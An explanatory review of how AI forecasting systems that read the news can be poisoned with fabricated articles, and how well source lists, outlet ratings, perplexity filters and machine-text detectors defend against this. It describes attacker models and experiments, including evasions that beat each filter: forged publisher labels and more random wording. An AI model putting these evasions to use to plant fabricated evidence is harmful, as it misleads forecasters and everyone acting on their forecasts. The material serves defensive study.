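# Screening the News That AI Forecasters Read: Source Lists, Outlet Ratings and Machine-Text Detection

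## How forecasting systems read the news, and how evidence is screened

AI forecasting systems estimate the likelihood of future events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates by June or a minister resigning before the year ends. Each system is built around a large language model that reads recent news about the event and gives a probability. Researchers call this judgmental forecasting, as opposed to statistical forecasting, which extrapolates from tables of past figures. Many of the questions these systems answer come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

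The models need the news because their knowledge stops where their training data ends. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested fourteen models without news and found that most did about as well as a constant answer of 50%, or worse. Systems that search have since become much stronger. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. On ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually good predictions. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it was still less accurate than the market price.

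A system of this kind depends on what its search returns, and almost anyone can publish an article that the search will find. Screening means deciding which of the returned articles the model may use.

### One question through the pipeline

A retrieval-augmented forecaster searches for articles on a question, gives them to a language model and returns a probability or a predicted value. Later researchers have used the design by Halawi and colleagues as a template. One of their sample questions, from Metaculus, reads "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" It opened on 17 April 2023, just after SpaceX called off a launch of the rocket because of a frozen valve. The question comes with a background paragraph that gives this history and resolution criteria that count a yes only if the rocket left the pad intact and under its own power by the end of 30 April.

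The system starts by having GPT-4 write search queries from the question and its background, using two different prompts. With the first, GPT-4 writes queries directly. With the second, it breaks the question into sub-questions first, which widens the search. For an election, the direct prompt leads to polling data, while the sub-questions also lead to campaign finances and economic indicators. For Starship, the sub-questions might lead to the valve repair or to SpaceX's record of missed launch dates.

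Each query then goes to two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News. The system takes the ten English-language articles that each service ranks highest for the query within a set range of dates. The results include a lot of irrelevant text, so a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, reads the title and first 250 words of every article and rates its relevance from 1 to 6. The system discards articles rated 3 or below. GPT-3.5 then summarizes each remaining article in at most 100 words, and the forecasting model receives the fifteen most relevant summaries.

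The standard GPT-4 and a version given extra training on forecasts that beat the human crowd then produce three forecasts each. The best prompt for the standard model asks for reasons the answer might be no, then reasons it might be yes, then a first probability, and finally a check against overconfidence and against the base rate (how often events of this sort happen).

The last step combines the six forecasts with a variant of the trimmed mean. The system halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and spreads the rest of that weight over the other five. Suppose the six forecasts for Starship were 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95. The plain average is 0.725, and the trimmed mean is about 0.70. This method reduces the effect of one outlying line of reasoning, but it does much less to limit the effect of a bad article, since all six forecasts draw on the same fifteen summaries.

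In later systems, the language model does the searching itself. In the AIA Forecaster, several agents, each a separate run of a language model with a search tool, work on the question independently. Each agent reads its first results, decides what is missing and searches again. A supervisor agent then reads the agents' reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, a statistical correction pushes the combined probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it. Alur and colleagues found that this adaptive searching beat a fixed set of queries with both search providers they tried. It also leads the system to read far more of the web on each question, through many different series of searches.

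### An attacker who can only publish

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) defines an attacker whose only ability is to publish text that a news crawler will collect. The text may appear on the attacker's own domain, a content farm, a site that imitates a wire service or a platform that takes user submissions. The attacker cannot alter or observe the retriever (the component that finds articles), the language model, the prompts or the queries. The attacker publishes a fabricated article, a news-like text about an invented event, so that a forecaster will retrieve it.

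*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) assumes an even more limited attacker, who knows only the question and the direction in which the forecast should move, and never learns whether the attempt worked. Stadie also helped design the AIA Forecaster, and the paper attacks a re-implementation of it. The attacker's article contains no instructions to the model, so a scanner for hidden commands has nothing to detect. Earlier attacks on retrieval systems mostly assumed more access, for instance to the retriever, which let the attacker tune a passage against it.

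The motive may be money or policy. A trader who holds contracts on an event gains if other traders' forecasting systems start to rate the event as more likely and their users buy. Governments use forecasts to decide what to prepare for, so a party that wants a certain decision can try to make the future that calls for it look probable. Neither needs to reverse the forecast completely, and Lu and Zhang point out that a shift of 0.2 is already worth having. Zhang and Stadie add an attacker who only wants to make the forecast useless and who publishes two articles that argue opposite ways.

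A published article can affect a forecast only if the crawler finds it in time and the search ranks it high enough. Both pairs of researchers bypassed the first step by placing their articles directly in a private copy of a news archive. But Zhang and Stadie note that the commercial indices behind web search include paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and outlets of low reputation as well as major newspapers.

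The pipeline already filters articles by relevance rating, but this is no defence against fabricated ones. The prompt by Halawi and colleagues instructs the rating model to consider only the information provided and not to consult outside sources. That is a sensible way to judge whether an article is on topic, but an article fabricated for the question is on topic by design. A genuine article on Starship might be mostly about the company's finances, while a fabricated one can discuss the launch date in every paragraph. When Lu and Zhang used the same six-point scale, their fabricated articles averaged 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4. In their main set-up, one small model both wrote the fabricated articles and made the forecasts, which may have widened the gap, though one would expect fabricated articles to score higher anyway. Raising the cut-off makes the problem worse, because it removes genuine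 articles faster than fabricated ones.

### The filters

Other filters use criteria besides topic. The simplest is an allowlist, which admits only articles from listed domains or publishers. Halawi and colleagues used a small one for web links in a question's background text, to avoid articles without reliable dates rather than deceptive ones. An exclusion list drops articles from the listed domains and admits everything else. Alur and colleagues used one to block the largest prediction markets, so that their system could not simply look up the market's probability. Both kinds of list depend on provenance, meaning where a text actually came from and how it arrived. A publisher's name in a data field is only a label and does not establish provenance.

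An outlet rating is a reliability score for a whole outlet or domain, assigned by human raters or a model. Whoever runs the forecaster can set a minimum score, which turns the ratings into an allowlist, or have the system pass the score along with the article and let the forecasting model weigh it. Either way, somebody has to decide how to treat unrated outlets.

A publication-history check uses how long a domain, outlet or author has been publishing, and when someone other than the publisher first recorded the page. A site that appeared last week with one story on it would fail. The outside record is essential because publishers' own dates are poor evidence. Lu and Zhang built an archive of 17.4 million articles that a crawler had collected between June 2024 and September 2025, and found declared publication dates from 1995 to 2029, so they used the crawler's timestamps instead. Date limits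 in search tools can also fail. When Alur and colleagues asked one tool for information up to July 2024, it returned a share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an old page.

Perplexity filters examine an article's prose rather than its source. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Because language models tend to write predictable text, which has low perplexity, the filter drops articles that score below a threshold, which the deployer usually sets by looking at genuine news. A machine-text detector also estimates whether a language model wrote the text, but it may use other signals and is often trained on examples of human and machine writing. Both methods test authorship rather than truth, so they can pass a lie written by a person and reject an accurate market report that an honest outlet produced by machine.

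Duplicate detection compares articles to find near-duplicates, which share most of their wording or content, and groups them so that ten copies of a story are not counted as ten confirmations. The useful result is a count of separate origins. Copying alone is not suspicious, since newspapers reprint agency reports every day, but a group of copies with no identifiable origin deserves suspicion.

These filters can be applied in the search tool, by restricting the domains it searches, in the index (the stored collection of articles that the tool searches), or to the retrieved articles.

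| Filter | Where it can act | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist or exclusion list | Search tool; index; after retrieval | A list, and domain names the attacker cannot forge |
| Outlet rating | Search tool, once turned into a list; otherwise index or after retrieval | A score for each outlet and a rule for outlets without one |
| Publication-history check | Index; after retrieval, by looking up each page | Crawl or registration records from a third party |
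| Perplexity filter | Index; after retrieval | The article's original text and a model to score it |
| Machine-text detector | Index; after retrieval | The article's original text and a detector |
| Duplicate detection | Index; in part after retrieval | Many articles side by side |

Most deployers do not own the index they search. A forecaster that searches the open web through a commercial service can inspect the results and, if the service allows it, restrict domains, but it cannot compare a story with copies that the search did not return. Zhang and Stadie encountered the same limit with partitioned retrieval, a different defence that splits the archive into separate parts and makes one forecast from each, so that a single article can affect only one forecast. This requires control of the index, which systems that search the open web lack.

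In the pipeline that Halawi and colleagues built, GPT-3.5 summarizes every article before the forecasting model sees it. A perplexity filter has to run before this step, because afterward it would measure GPT-3.5's prose instead of the article's. Source checks also have to come first, because the summary prompt does not mention the publisher.

### Measuring the damage and the cost

Researchers usually measure a forecast's quality with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The Starship question resolved yes on 20 April, so a forecast of 0.7 would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 0.4 would have scored 0.36. Researchers average the score over many questions. On 914 test questions, Halawi and colleagues reported averages of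 0.208 for the best model without news, 0.179 for their full system and 0.149 for the human crowd.

The same score gives a rough idea of how much news improves forecasts, and so how much of that improvement an over-strict filter could lose. When the standard GPT-4 was the only forecaster, removing the news search worsened the system's score from 0.186 to 0.206. In the more recent work by Alur and colleagues, which used prediction-market questions and withheld the market price, the score was 0.085 with adaptive search and 0.116 with no search.

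An average Brier score can be a misleading measure of an attack. Suppose an attacker moves a forecast from 0.4 to 0.7. If the event happens, the score improves from 0.36 to 0.09; if it does not, the score worsens from 0.16 to 0.49. Over many questions, an attacker who guesses the outcome correctly about half the time makes the average only slightly worse, even though every forecast has moved as the attacker intended.

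The reversal rate avoids this by counting only the forecasts that opposed the attacker's direction. It is the share of those forecasts that moved to the attacker's side, with 0.5 as the dividing line for yes/no questions. If an attacker wants a yes on 200 questions and the undisturbed system leans towards no on 120 of them, only those 120 count. If 90 of them end above 0.5, the reversal rate is 75%. Lu and Zhang call this the flip rate. It needs a baseline because language models can give different answers to the same question. When Lu and Zhang reran one of their systems with only the random seed changed, 12% of forecasts crossed the line. The rate also doesn't measure how far a forecast moves. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a reversal but a move from 0.05 to 0.45 does not, so researchers often report the average shift in probability as well.

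A filter's false-removal rate is the share of genuine articles it discards. Zhang and Stadie tested a filter in which a language model reads each retrieved passage on its own and judges whether it is fabricated. The filter caught nearly every fabricated article but also removed 34% of the genuine passages. Relevance ratings can also miss useful articles. Halawi and colleagues checked 169 articles and found that the quick rating, based on the title and opening words, missed about a quarter of those that GPT-4 judged relevant after reading them in full.

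Coverage is the share of the genuine, relevant evidence on a question that remains after filtering. It can be very low for individual questions even when the overall false-removal rate is low. For example, an allowlist of large international outlets might keep 95% of all genuine articles in an archive. A question about a European election might lose one article in twenty, while a question about a provincial mining permit, covered only by two local papers, could lose all of its articles. The mining question is close to a data void, a topic on which reliable outlets publish little or nothing, so a search returns material from other sources.

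Even without a source filter on the search results, 16% of forecasts in the test by Halawi and colleagues had fewer than five relevant articles. On the questions they used for tuning, the system's Brier score improved as the number of articles rose. Removing three articles probably changes little when the model has twenty, but leaves it with only one when it has four.

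## What screening can achieve in theory

How much a forecaster loses by discarding an article depends on how far the article should have moved the forecast. The likelihood ratio measures this, and it also gives a precise meaning to a source's reputation.

### Reputation as a likelihood ratio

For a report of some event, the ratio is

P(report | event) / P(report | no event).

A report's likelihood ratio is the chance that the source publishes the report if the event has happened, divided by the chance that it publishes the report if the event has not. Under Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies the odds on the event by this ratio.

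In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a minister has privately offered to resign, which is odds of 1 to 9. A careful newspaper would report a real offer 80% of the time and a non-existent one 1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 80. Its report raises the odds to 80 to 9, or about 90%. A gossip site would also report a real offer 80% of the time, but it would report a non-existent one 20% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so its report raises the odds only to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Both outlets report real offers equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often they report offers that were never made.

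The ratio applies to the event in the article. The forecaster still has to judge what a private offer means for the forecast question, such as whether the minister leaves before the year ends, and checking the source does not help with that.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the same quantity for a reader who follows Bayes' rule. If a source is right with probability r, and its mistakes land on this particular wrong answer with probability ν, the log of the ratio is

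log(r / (1 − r)) − log ν.

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so ν is 1 and the ratio is r / (1 − r). A source that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4, and a source has to be right almost 99% of the time to reach 80. With more possible answers, a report from the same source is stronger evidence. If a party is choosing among six candidates for leader and the source's mistakes fall evenly on the five wrong names, ν is 0.2 and a reliability of 80% gives a ratio of 20, because a mistaken source would probably have named someone else. This higher ratio assumes the mistakes are accidental. If they are all planted stories naming the attacker's candidate, ν is 1 and the ratio is 4 again.

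### Why a good record fails under attack

A source's record shows how often it was wrong across everything it covered, but an attacker chooses the particular questions on which the source will be wrong.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the careful newspaper covers 1,000 questions and an attacker targets ten of them. On those ten, a forged press release or a bribed contributor raises the chance of a false report from 1% to 20%. The newspaper's average across all 1,000 questions rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. A forecaster who relies on the newspaper's record uses a ratio of about 67 and arrives at 88%. On the ten targeted questions, the correct ratio is 4, which gives 31%. A longer record wouldn't help, because the average is already correct but doesn't apply to those ten questions.

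Researchers in truth discovery, who try to recover correct facts from sources that disagree, have tested a version of this attack. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains that their methods usually work without supervision, so they have to estimate each source's reliability from the same conflicting data. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava built an algorithm that does this and also discounts sources that seem to copy. They simulated 25 ordinary sources and added a group of falsifiers that all gave the same wrong value for a chosen fact. One falsifier produced its own data and the others copied from it.

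When the falsifiers copied everything, even 1,000 of them could not get a single false value accepted. But four were enough when the lead falsifier was right about everything except its target, and the others copied 80% of its values and filled in the rest at random. The same kind of group needed more than 700 members to falsify five facts. These were simulated sources giving fixed values, so the counts do not carry over to news outlets. Weighting outlets by their record would probably still make widespread lying hard but leave a single well-chosen lie easy, and an attacker who holds one contract needs only one lie to succeed.

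Errors also do more damage when they match what the reader already finds plausible. Kawada and Kellis tested twelve language models on arithmetic, logic and science problems and found that the models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they had already assigned it a fair probability. Two sources with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in the harm they do. A forecaster faces a similar danger from a fabricated event that fits the rest of the news.

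### Most of what a filter removes is genuine

Filters that judge the article instead of the source have a different problem. Fabricated articles are rare, so most of what these filters remove can be genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 retrieved passages are fabricated and that a filter removes 99.7% of them. If it also removes 34% of the genuine passages, the rate Zhang and Stadie measured for their passage filter, it discards about 337 genuine passages along with the 10 fabricated ones, and only about 3% of what it removes is fabricated. If it removes 5% of the genuine passages, the level at which Lu and Zhang set their perplexity filter, it discards about 50 of them, and about 17% of what it removes is fabricated.

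Even the stricter filter leaves a much cleaner set, reducing the share of fabricated passages from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 22,000. A flag from this filter is weak evidence of fabrication, with a likelihood ratio of about 3 (99.7 / 34), but a pass is strong evidence that a passage is genuine, with a ratio of 220 (66 / 0.3).

That strong evidence disappears once the attacker adapts. If half of the fabricated passages get through, five remain among about 658, so the filter has removed a third of the genuine news to reduce the fabricated share from 1% to 0.8%. If fabricated passages pass more often than genuine ones, their share rises, as happened when Lu and Zhang raised the cut-off for relevance.

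The assumed average of 1% also hides large differences between questions. Most questions probably have no attacker, and on those every passage the filter removes is genuine. On an attacked question with four genuine articles and one fabricated one, the 34% filter removes the fabrication and, on average, 1.4 genuine articles. An article removed by this filter is more likely to be fabricated than genuine only if fabrications make up more than about a quarter of the search results. For the 5% filter, the threshold is about one in twenty. A deployer who can guess which questions are worth attacking could use a strict filter on those and a lenient one elsewhere.

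### Losing every article on a question

If a filter removes each relevant article independently with probability r, it removes all n genuine articles on a question with probability rⁿ.

| Genuine articles on the question | All lost if r = 0.34 | All lost if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.00003% |

Under the strict filter, a question whose only evidence is one local report has a one-in-three chance of losing it. The forecaster then relies on what the model already knew, unless a fabricated article has passed the filter, in which case the forecaster reads only that article.

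Reprints give little protection against losing a report to the filter. A filter that rejects one agency report for its wording will probably reject all five copies, so n is closer to one than to five.

With an allowlist, removals are correlated by design, because it accepts or rejects whole outlets. The outlets that cover a provincial mining permit tend to be alike: small, local and unknown to whoever compiled the list. If the list omits one of them, it probably omits the others. Suppose every question has five genuine articles, and on one question in twenty all five come from unlisted local outlets. The overall false-removal rate is 5%. If removals were independent, the filter would leave about one question in three million with nothing. The allowlist does so to one in twenty. (These figures are again invented.)

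Real collections of sources can be just as uneven. Dong, Saha and Srivastava, in *Less is More*, looked at the computer science books that 894 online bookstores offered through the website AbeBooks. The largest store listed 1,096 of the 1,265 books, and the ten largest together listed 1,250. Finding the last 15 books took another 527 stores, added in order of size. An allowlist of the ten largest stores would cover almost 99% of the books but none of those 15.

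### What each signal costs to forge

A signal keeps a high likelihood ratio under attack only if it is hard to fake. Wording is among the easiest signals to fake, because an attacker can have a language model rewrite an article as often as necessary and run a detector on each version before publishing.

The declared publisher and date are easy to fake if the attacker fills in those fields. Kawada and Kellis argue more generally that if an attacker can write the same text that a trusted source could, no reader can tell the origin from the text alone, so the attacker receives whatever extra trust the reader gives to that source. The allowlist that Lu and Zhang tested failed in this way. It stopped articles from unknown domains, but not articles with a listed publisher's name in the publisher field.

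Control of a domain is harder to fake because the evidence lies outside the text. The forecaster can fetch the page from the publisher's own site, or check a cryptographic tag that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. New domains are cheap, so the check is useful only if the forecaster requires a particular domain. To publish on an established newspaper's site, an attacker has to break in, deceive an editor or pay for placement. Paying may well be the easiest, since press-release wires publish customers' texts on their own domains. A domain check confirms only that the text came from that domain.

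An attacker can get a site with years of history by buying an abandoned news site and its archive, or by running a site honestly for years, like the falsifiers who were right about everything except their target. Third-party crawl records make it hard to fake a site's history, but they don't necessarily show that the site has changed owners.

Several independent reports are usually the hardest evidence to forge, because the attacker has to corrupt each source separately. They are also very informative, because the ratios of independent reports multiply. Three gossip sites with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 64, which raises a 10% forecast to about 88%, almost as high as the careful newspaper does alone. If two of the sites copied the third, the combined ratio is only 4, and the forecast should rise to 31%, the same as after one report.

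It is hard to tell whether reports are independent. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give two examples of rumours that spread across the web: the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false second bankruptcy of United Airlines. An attacker can publish many copies of a false story with little more effort than one article takes, so agreement between reports is only as reliable a signal as the method for detecting copies.

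An attacker weighs these costs against the gain. Suppose a moved forecast is worth $5,000 to a trader and an old news site costs $20,000 (both figures are invented). Buying the site for one question would lose money, but using it for fifty would cost only $400 per question. A deployer can make this harder by removing an outlet as soon as one of its reports turns out to be invented, so that the attacker has to buy another. To do this, the deployer has to go back and check old reports, and will also remove some honest outlets that were deceived.

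### Dropping a source or down-weighting it

A reader who knew every likelihood ratio and applied Bayes' rule perfectly would have no reason to drop any source. A report with a ratio of 4 carries information, and one with a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. The case for dropping sources depends on readers not knowing the ratios and not applying the rule perfectly.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, explain how to weight sources instead. A source with accuracy A, on a question with n possible wrong answers, gets the score

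log(nA / (1 − A)).

A source's score is the log of the likelihood ratio when mistakes fall evenly on the wrong answers. The algorithm adds up the scores behind each answer, after discounting each source's score for the probability that it copied. In one example from the paper, three sources with accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 name three different employers for the same researcher, and there are five possible wrong answers. A plain vote is a tie, but the weighted method gives the first source's answer a probability of about 0.9. Estimates of accuracy depend on which answers are true, and estimates of which answers are true depend on accuracy, so the algorithm starts with equal accuracies and recalculates both until they stop changing.

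Under this formula, it is risky to treat every outlet on an allowlist as always right. The score grows without limit as A approaches 1, so a source assigned an accuracy of exactly 1 would outweigh any number of others.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists for books sold through AbeBooks. Plain voting gave the correct list for 71% of 100 checked books. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised this to 79%, and it rose to 89% when the method also allowed for copying and for similar answers. Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy, as a vote among only the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most was correct 58% of the time.

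*Less is More* compares weighting sources with leaving some out. Suppose three independent sources answer yes/no questions correctly 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, less often than the best source alone, because the two weak sources can outvote the strong one. Log-odds weights prevent this by giving the strong source a weight of 2.2 and the weak ones 0.4 each. Dong and colleagues prove that, with suitable weighting, adding another source never lowers accuracy, provided the sources are independent and each is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. An outlet that fabricates on a chosen question breaks the second condition.

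A simpler weighting by accuracy, which lacks this guarantee, helped little with the AbeBooks data. Dong and colleagues added the bookstores one by one, starting with the most accurate. Voting produced at most 93 correct author lists out of 100, using 583 stores, and only 78 using all 894. The weighted method produced 80 using all the stores, even though its weights came from the same 100 books used for the test. Leaving out the 311 least accurate stores therefore improved the results much more than weighting did.

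A news pipeline can apply down-weighting when it ranks articles. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. They multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.3 for AI-generated text. Over ten queries with five results each, misleading documents took 16 of the 50 places before the change and 14 after it, though they took more places on two of the queries. The test was very small, but a close match can overcome a low weight. With invented similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, a fabricated user post weighted at 0.4 scores 0.36, while a loosely related news article weighted at 0.75 scores 0.30. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also note that an attacker could avoid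 the penalty with a false source label.

The alternative is to give the reliability score to the forecasting model, but the model may not weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that nine models gave their own prior odds a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65 after seeing an outside answer, whereas Bayes' rule gives them a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.4, a forecasting model that read the gossip site's report would raise its 10% forecast to about 62% instead of 31%. The weight may well be different for news, but a model with this tendency would overreact even to a report whose reliability it knew exactly.

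Kawada and Kellis also work out when an imperfect reader is better off without a source. Let G be the reader's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy when the source gives a correct answer, and P₋ its accuracy when the source gives a wrong one. If P₊ is higher than P₋, the source helps only if its reliability is above

(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋).

If P₊ is 0.95 and P₋ is 0.2, to take illustrative values, a reader who is right 60% of the time alone benefits from any source that is more than 53% reliable. A reader who is right 90% of the time needs a source that is more than 93% reliable. No single cut-off for outlets suits both readers, and a mediocre local paper may be worth reading on an obscure question even if it would only do harm on a well-covered one. But obscure questions are also where an attacker's claims are least likely to be contradicted by other sources.

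One compromise is to admit unverified outlets but limit their influence. The system could make one forecast with their articles and one without, and allow the odds to differ by at most a factor of 4. Unverified reports could then raise a 10% forecast to at most 31%. The limit has to apply to all unverified outlets together, because if each outlet had its own limit, an attacker with ten new domains could multiply the odds by 4 ten times.

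## Experiments on forecasters fed fabricated articles

Two papers, one by Lu and Zhang and the other by Zhang and Stadie, tested filters on working forecasters. Each compared a system's forecasts with and without fabricated articles among its news. Lu and Zhang tried an allowlist, a perplexity filter and a stricter relevance cut-off on small open models. Zhang and Stadie used much stronger models and tried their passage filter, in which a language model judges the passages. The allowlist, the perplexity filter and the language-model judge all stopped the basic attack, but a simple change to the attack got past each of them. Against the judge, that change also reduced the attack's effect by more than half.

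### How the experiments worked

Lu and Zhang took 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, two-thirds of them originally from Polymarket. Only 15% had resolved yes. Their forecasters followed the pipeline of Halawi and colleagues and searched the archive of 17.4 million articles, limited to those the crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast. Two forecasters ran on Qwen2.5-7B and a third on Hermes 3 8B, both of which fit on a single graphics card. The standard Qwen forecaster kept at most ten articles, all rated 4 or higher for relevance. A cautious version kept at most five, all rated 5 or 6, and its prompt emphasised base rates and scepticism towards reports from a single source.

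Even an honest article might move a forecast, so Lu and Zhang also tested a placebo of five balanced articles per question. With the standard forecaster, the placebo raised the average probability by 0.04 and moved 30% of the forecasts that had been below 0.5 to above 0.5.

Zhang and Stadie used news and questions from 2026. Of the questions, 183 were about stock returns and 308 came from prediction markets on sports, politics and economic releases. They ran five models from five companies: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. To check for prior knowledge of the period, they asked each model about 20 dated events from 2026 without giving it any news, and every answer was "unknown".

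The simplest of the eight systems searched once and made one forecast from five passages. The most elaborate were versions of the AIA Forecaster and xAI's ForecastBench entry that the researchers rebuilt from public descriptions, with a frozen archive in place of web search. In some runs, the researchers placed the fabricated article at the top of the search results to test how a model responds to an article it has read. In others, they added it to the archive to measure how often the system's own search found it. A model that was not being tested wrote each article under the name of a fictional news wire, and one of the researchers read every article before using it.

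### What the articles did without a filter

With the standard Qwen forecaster, one article arguing for yes reversed 56% of the forecasts that had leaned no and raised the average probability by 0.13. Five articles reversed 74%, and ten reversed 89%. The placebo, which used balanced articles, reversed 30%, so the slant of the five articles accounts for about 44 percentage points.

One question was whether Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, would be insolvent in 2025. The forecaster gave a probability of 15% after reading genuine news and 95% after reading five fabricated reports, one of which announced a bankruptcy filing. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented events as confirmed.

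Articles arguing for "no" also worked, reversing 62% of the forecasts that had favored "yes". They improved the average Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217 because most of the questions resolved "no".

Stronger models were no more resistant to fabricated articles. In tests by Zhang and Stadie, placing one such article first among five passages reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had disagreed with it. Rerunning the stock forecasts without the article reversed 17%. Prediction-market forecasts reversed 5% of the time when the search had missed the article. Reversals were most common on political questions, at 88%, and least common on sports questions, at 51%.

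Most of this came from the invented event, since a genuine new article had much less effect. Each stock forecast amounts to a decision of up, down, or no call if the predicted move is too small to act on. A fabricated article changed 64% of these decisions, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same position.

The multi-agent systems retrieved the fabricated article far more often than a single search did. On stock questions, the AIA re-implementation retrieved it in 88% of runs and the xAI re-implementation in 90%, compared with 17% for a single search. Reading more sources weakened the article's effect, but this protection depended mostly on the model. With Gemini, GPT and GLM, the AIA design reversed 54% of opposing forecasts when the article was among its results, compared with 80% for a single search. With Grok 4.20, the AIA design reversed 96%.

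These archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and a fabricated article might be harder to find on the open web. But Lu and Zhang's forecasters searched a far larger archive and still retrieved 84% of the fabricated articles. They had an advantage because they took the top twenty results, while the single search took five.

The models gave the invented event as the reason for 95% of the single-search forecasts, and only 6% of the explanations included any doubt about whether it had happened. The AIA supervisor expressed doubt more often. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted that the only source for the event was one wire report or that other coverage did not mention it. But the system lets the supervisor replace the agents' average only when the supervisor's confidence is high, and that happened in 10 of 300 runs.

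In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) had earlier inserted fabricated evidence into the prompts of another small forecaster. Its reasoning obscured the influence of that evidence in only 2.9% of cases. A user who has time to read the reasoning before acting can therefore often see which article moved the forecast.

### Filtering by publisher

Lu and Zhang tested an allowlist of the 2,000 publishers with the most articles in their archive, out of about 10,600. They applied it and the perplexity filter to the standard Qwen forecaster, with five articles per question arguing for yes. For comparison, just rerunning the forecaster moved 12% of forecasts across 0.5.

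| Filter | Fabricated articles | Average shift towards yes | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | +0.215 | 74% |
| Allowlist | Labelled with unlisted publishers | −0.004 | 14% |
| Allowlist | Labelled with listed publishers | +0.213 | 77% |
| Perplexity filter | Standard | About 0 | None passed the filter |
| Perplexity filter | Written with more random word choice | +0.174 | 67% |

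The allowlist eliminated the effect of articles from unlisted publishers, but it did not reduce the effect of articles falsely labelled as coming from listed ones, because it didn't check whether the articles appeared on those publishers' websites.

Without an attack, the forecaster's Brier score was 0.248 with the allowlist and 0.250 without it, but this is weak evidence that the allowlist does no harm. The same forecaster scored 0.159 when it read no news, and a constant forecast of 15% would have scored 0.127. If news makes a forecaster worse, removing good articles need not hurt its score, so this test could hardly have detected their loss. Lu and Zhang report neither the allowlist's false-removal rate nor its coverage on individual questions.

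Ranking publishers by output is also a crude way to choose them, because it could include a busy content farm and would probably exclude a careful local paper that publishes ten stories a week.

Lu and Zhang also tested publisher labels with no filter in place. They attributed the same articles to major wire services, then to obscure domains, then to the archive's most frequent outlets. The average shifts were 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214, and they concluded that the forecaster ignores provenance. A simpler explanation may be that the label never reached the forecaster, which works from summaries of the articles. The published prompts for rating and summarizing articles have no separate field for the publisher.

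Models seem to respond to a source they can see. All the models tested in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) preferred information with a named source to information without one. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, found a much larger effect in an automated stock trader built on GPT-4o-mini. A false report that a company's chief executive had been arrested changed the trader's decision every time. The same claim never changed the decision when they removed either the reference to federal investigators or the words that marked the report as breaking news. They ran each wording only five times on a single stock, so these rates are rough.

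This sensitivity gives no protection, because the attacker writes the article and can name any source in it. Zhang and Stadie's forecasting prompt showed the model a source for every passage, and their fabricated articles still succeeded when attributed to a wire service that does not exist. Neither pair of researchers gave the model a reliability score for each outlet, which might have more effect than a name.

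### Filtering by wording and relevance

The perplexity filter worked well on ordinary machine-written text. The median perplexity was 2.9 for the fabricated articles and 8.9 for genuine news. Lu and Zhang set the threshold to discard 5% of genuine articles, and the filter then removed every fabricated one. The same model had written the fabricated articles and measured their perplexity, which made detection easier. When a different model measured perplexity, the filter caught 92% of them.

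To evade the filter, Lu and Zhang had the writing model choose its words more randomly. The filter measures how predictable the wording is, which an attacker can change without changing the story. The median perplexity rose to 5.8, and the share of articles caught fell to 31%. Before filtering, the new articles reversed 75% of opposing forecasts, about the same as the originals, and the ones that passed the filter still reversed 67%. Catching even half of the new articles would require raising the threshold to 5.8, which would also discard more than 5% of genuine news.

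With newer writing models, the attacker may not need this change. Zhang and Stadie scored their own articles with Binoculars, a machine-text detector based on perplexity, although they did not use the scores to select articles. Of 230 articles drafted for prediction-market questions, 226 scored within the range of genuine news. For articles on stocks, the share was between 56% and 75%, depending on the period. They ran the detector on two small and very old GPT-2 models, so a stronger version might do better. The articles had also been through checks on features such as sentence length and punctuation, which may have removed the clumsiest ones.

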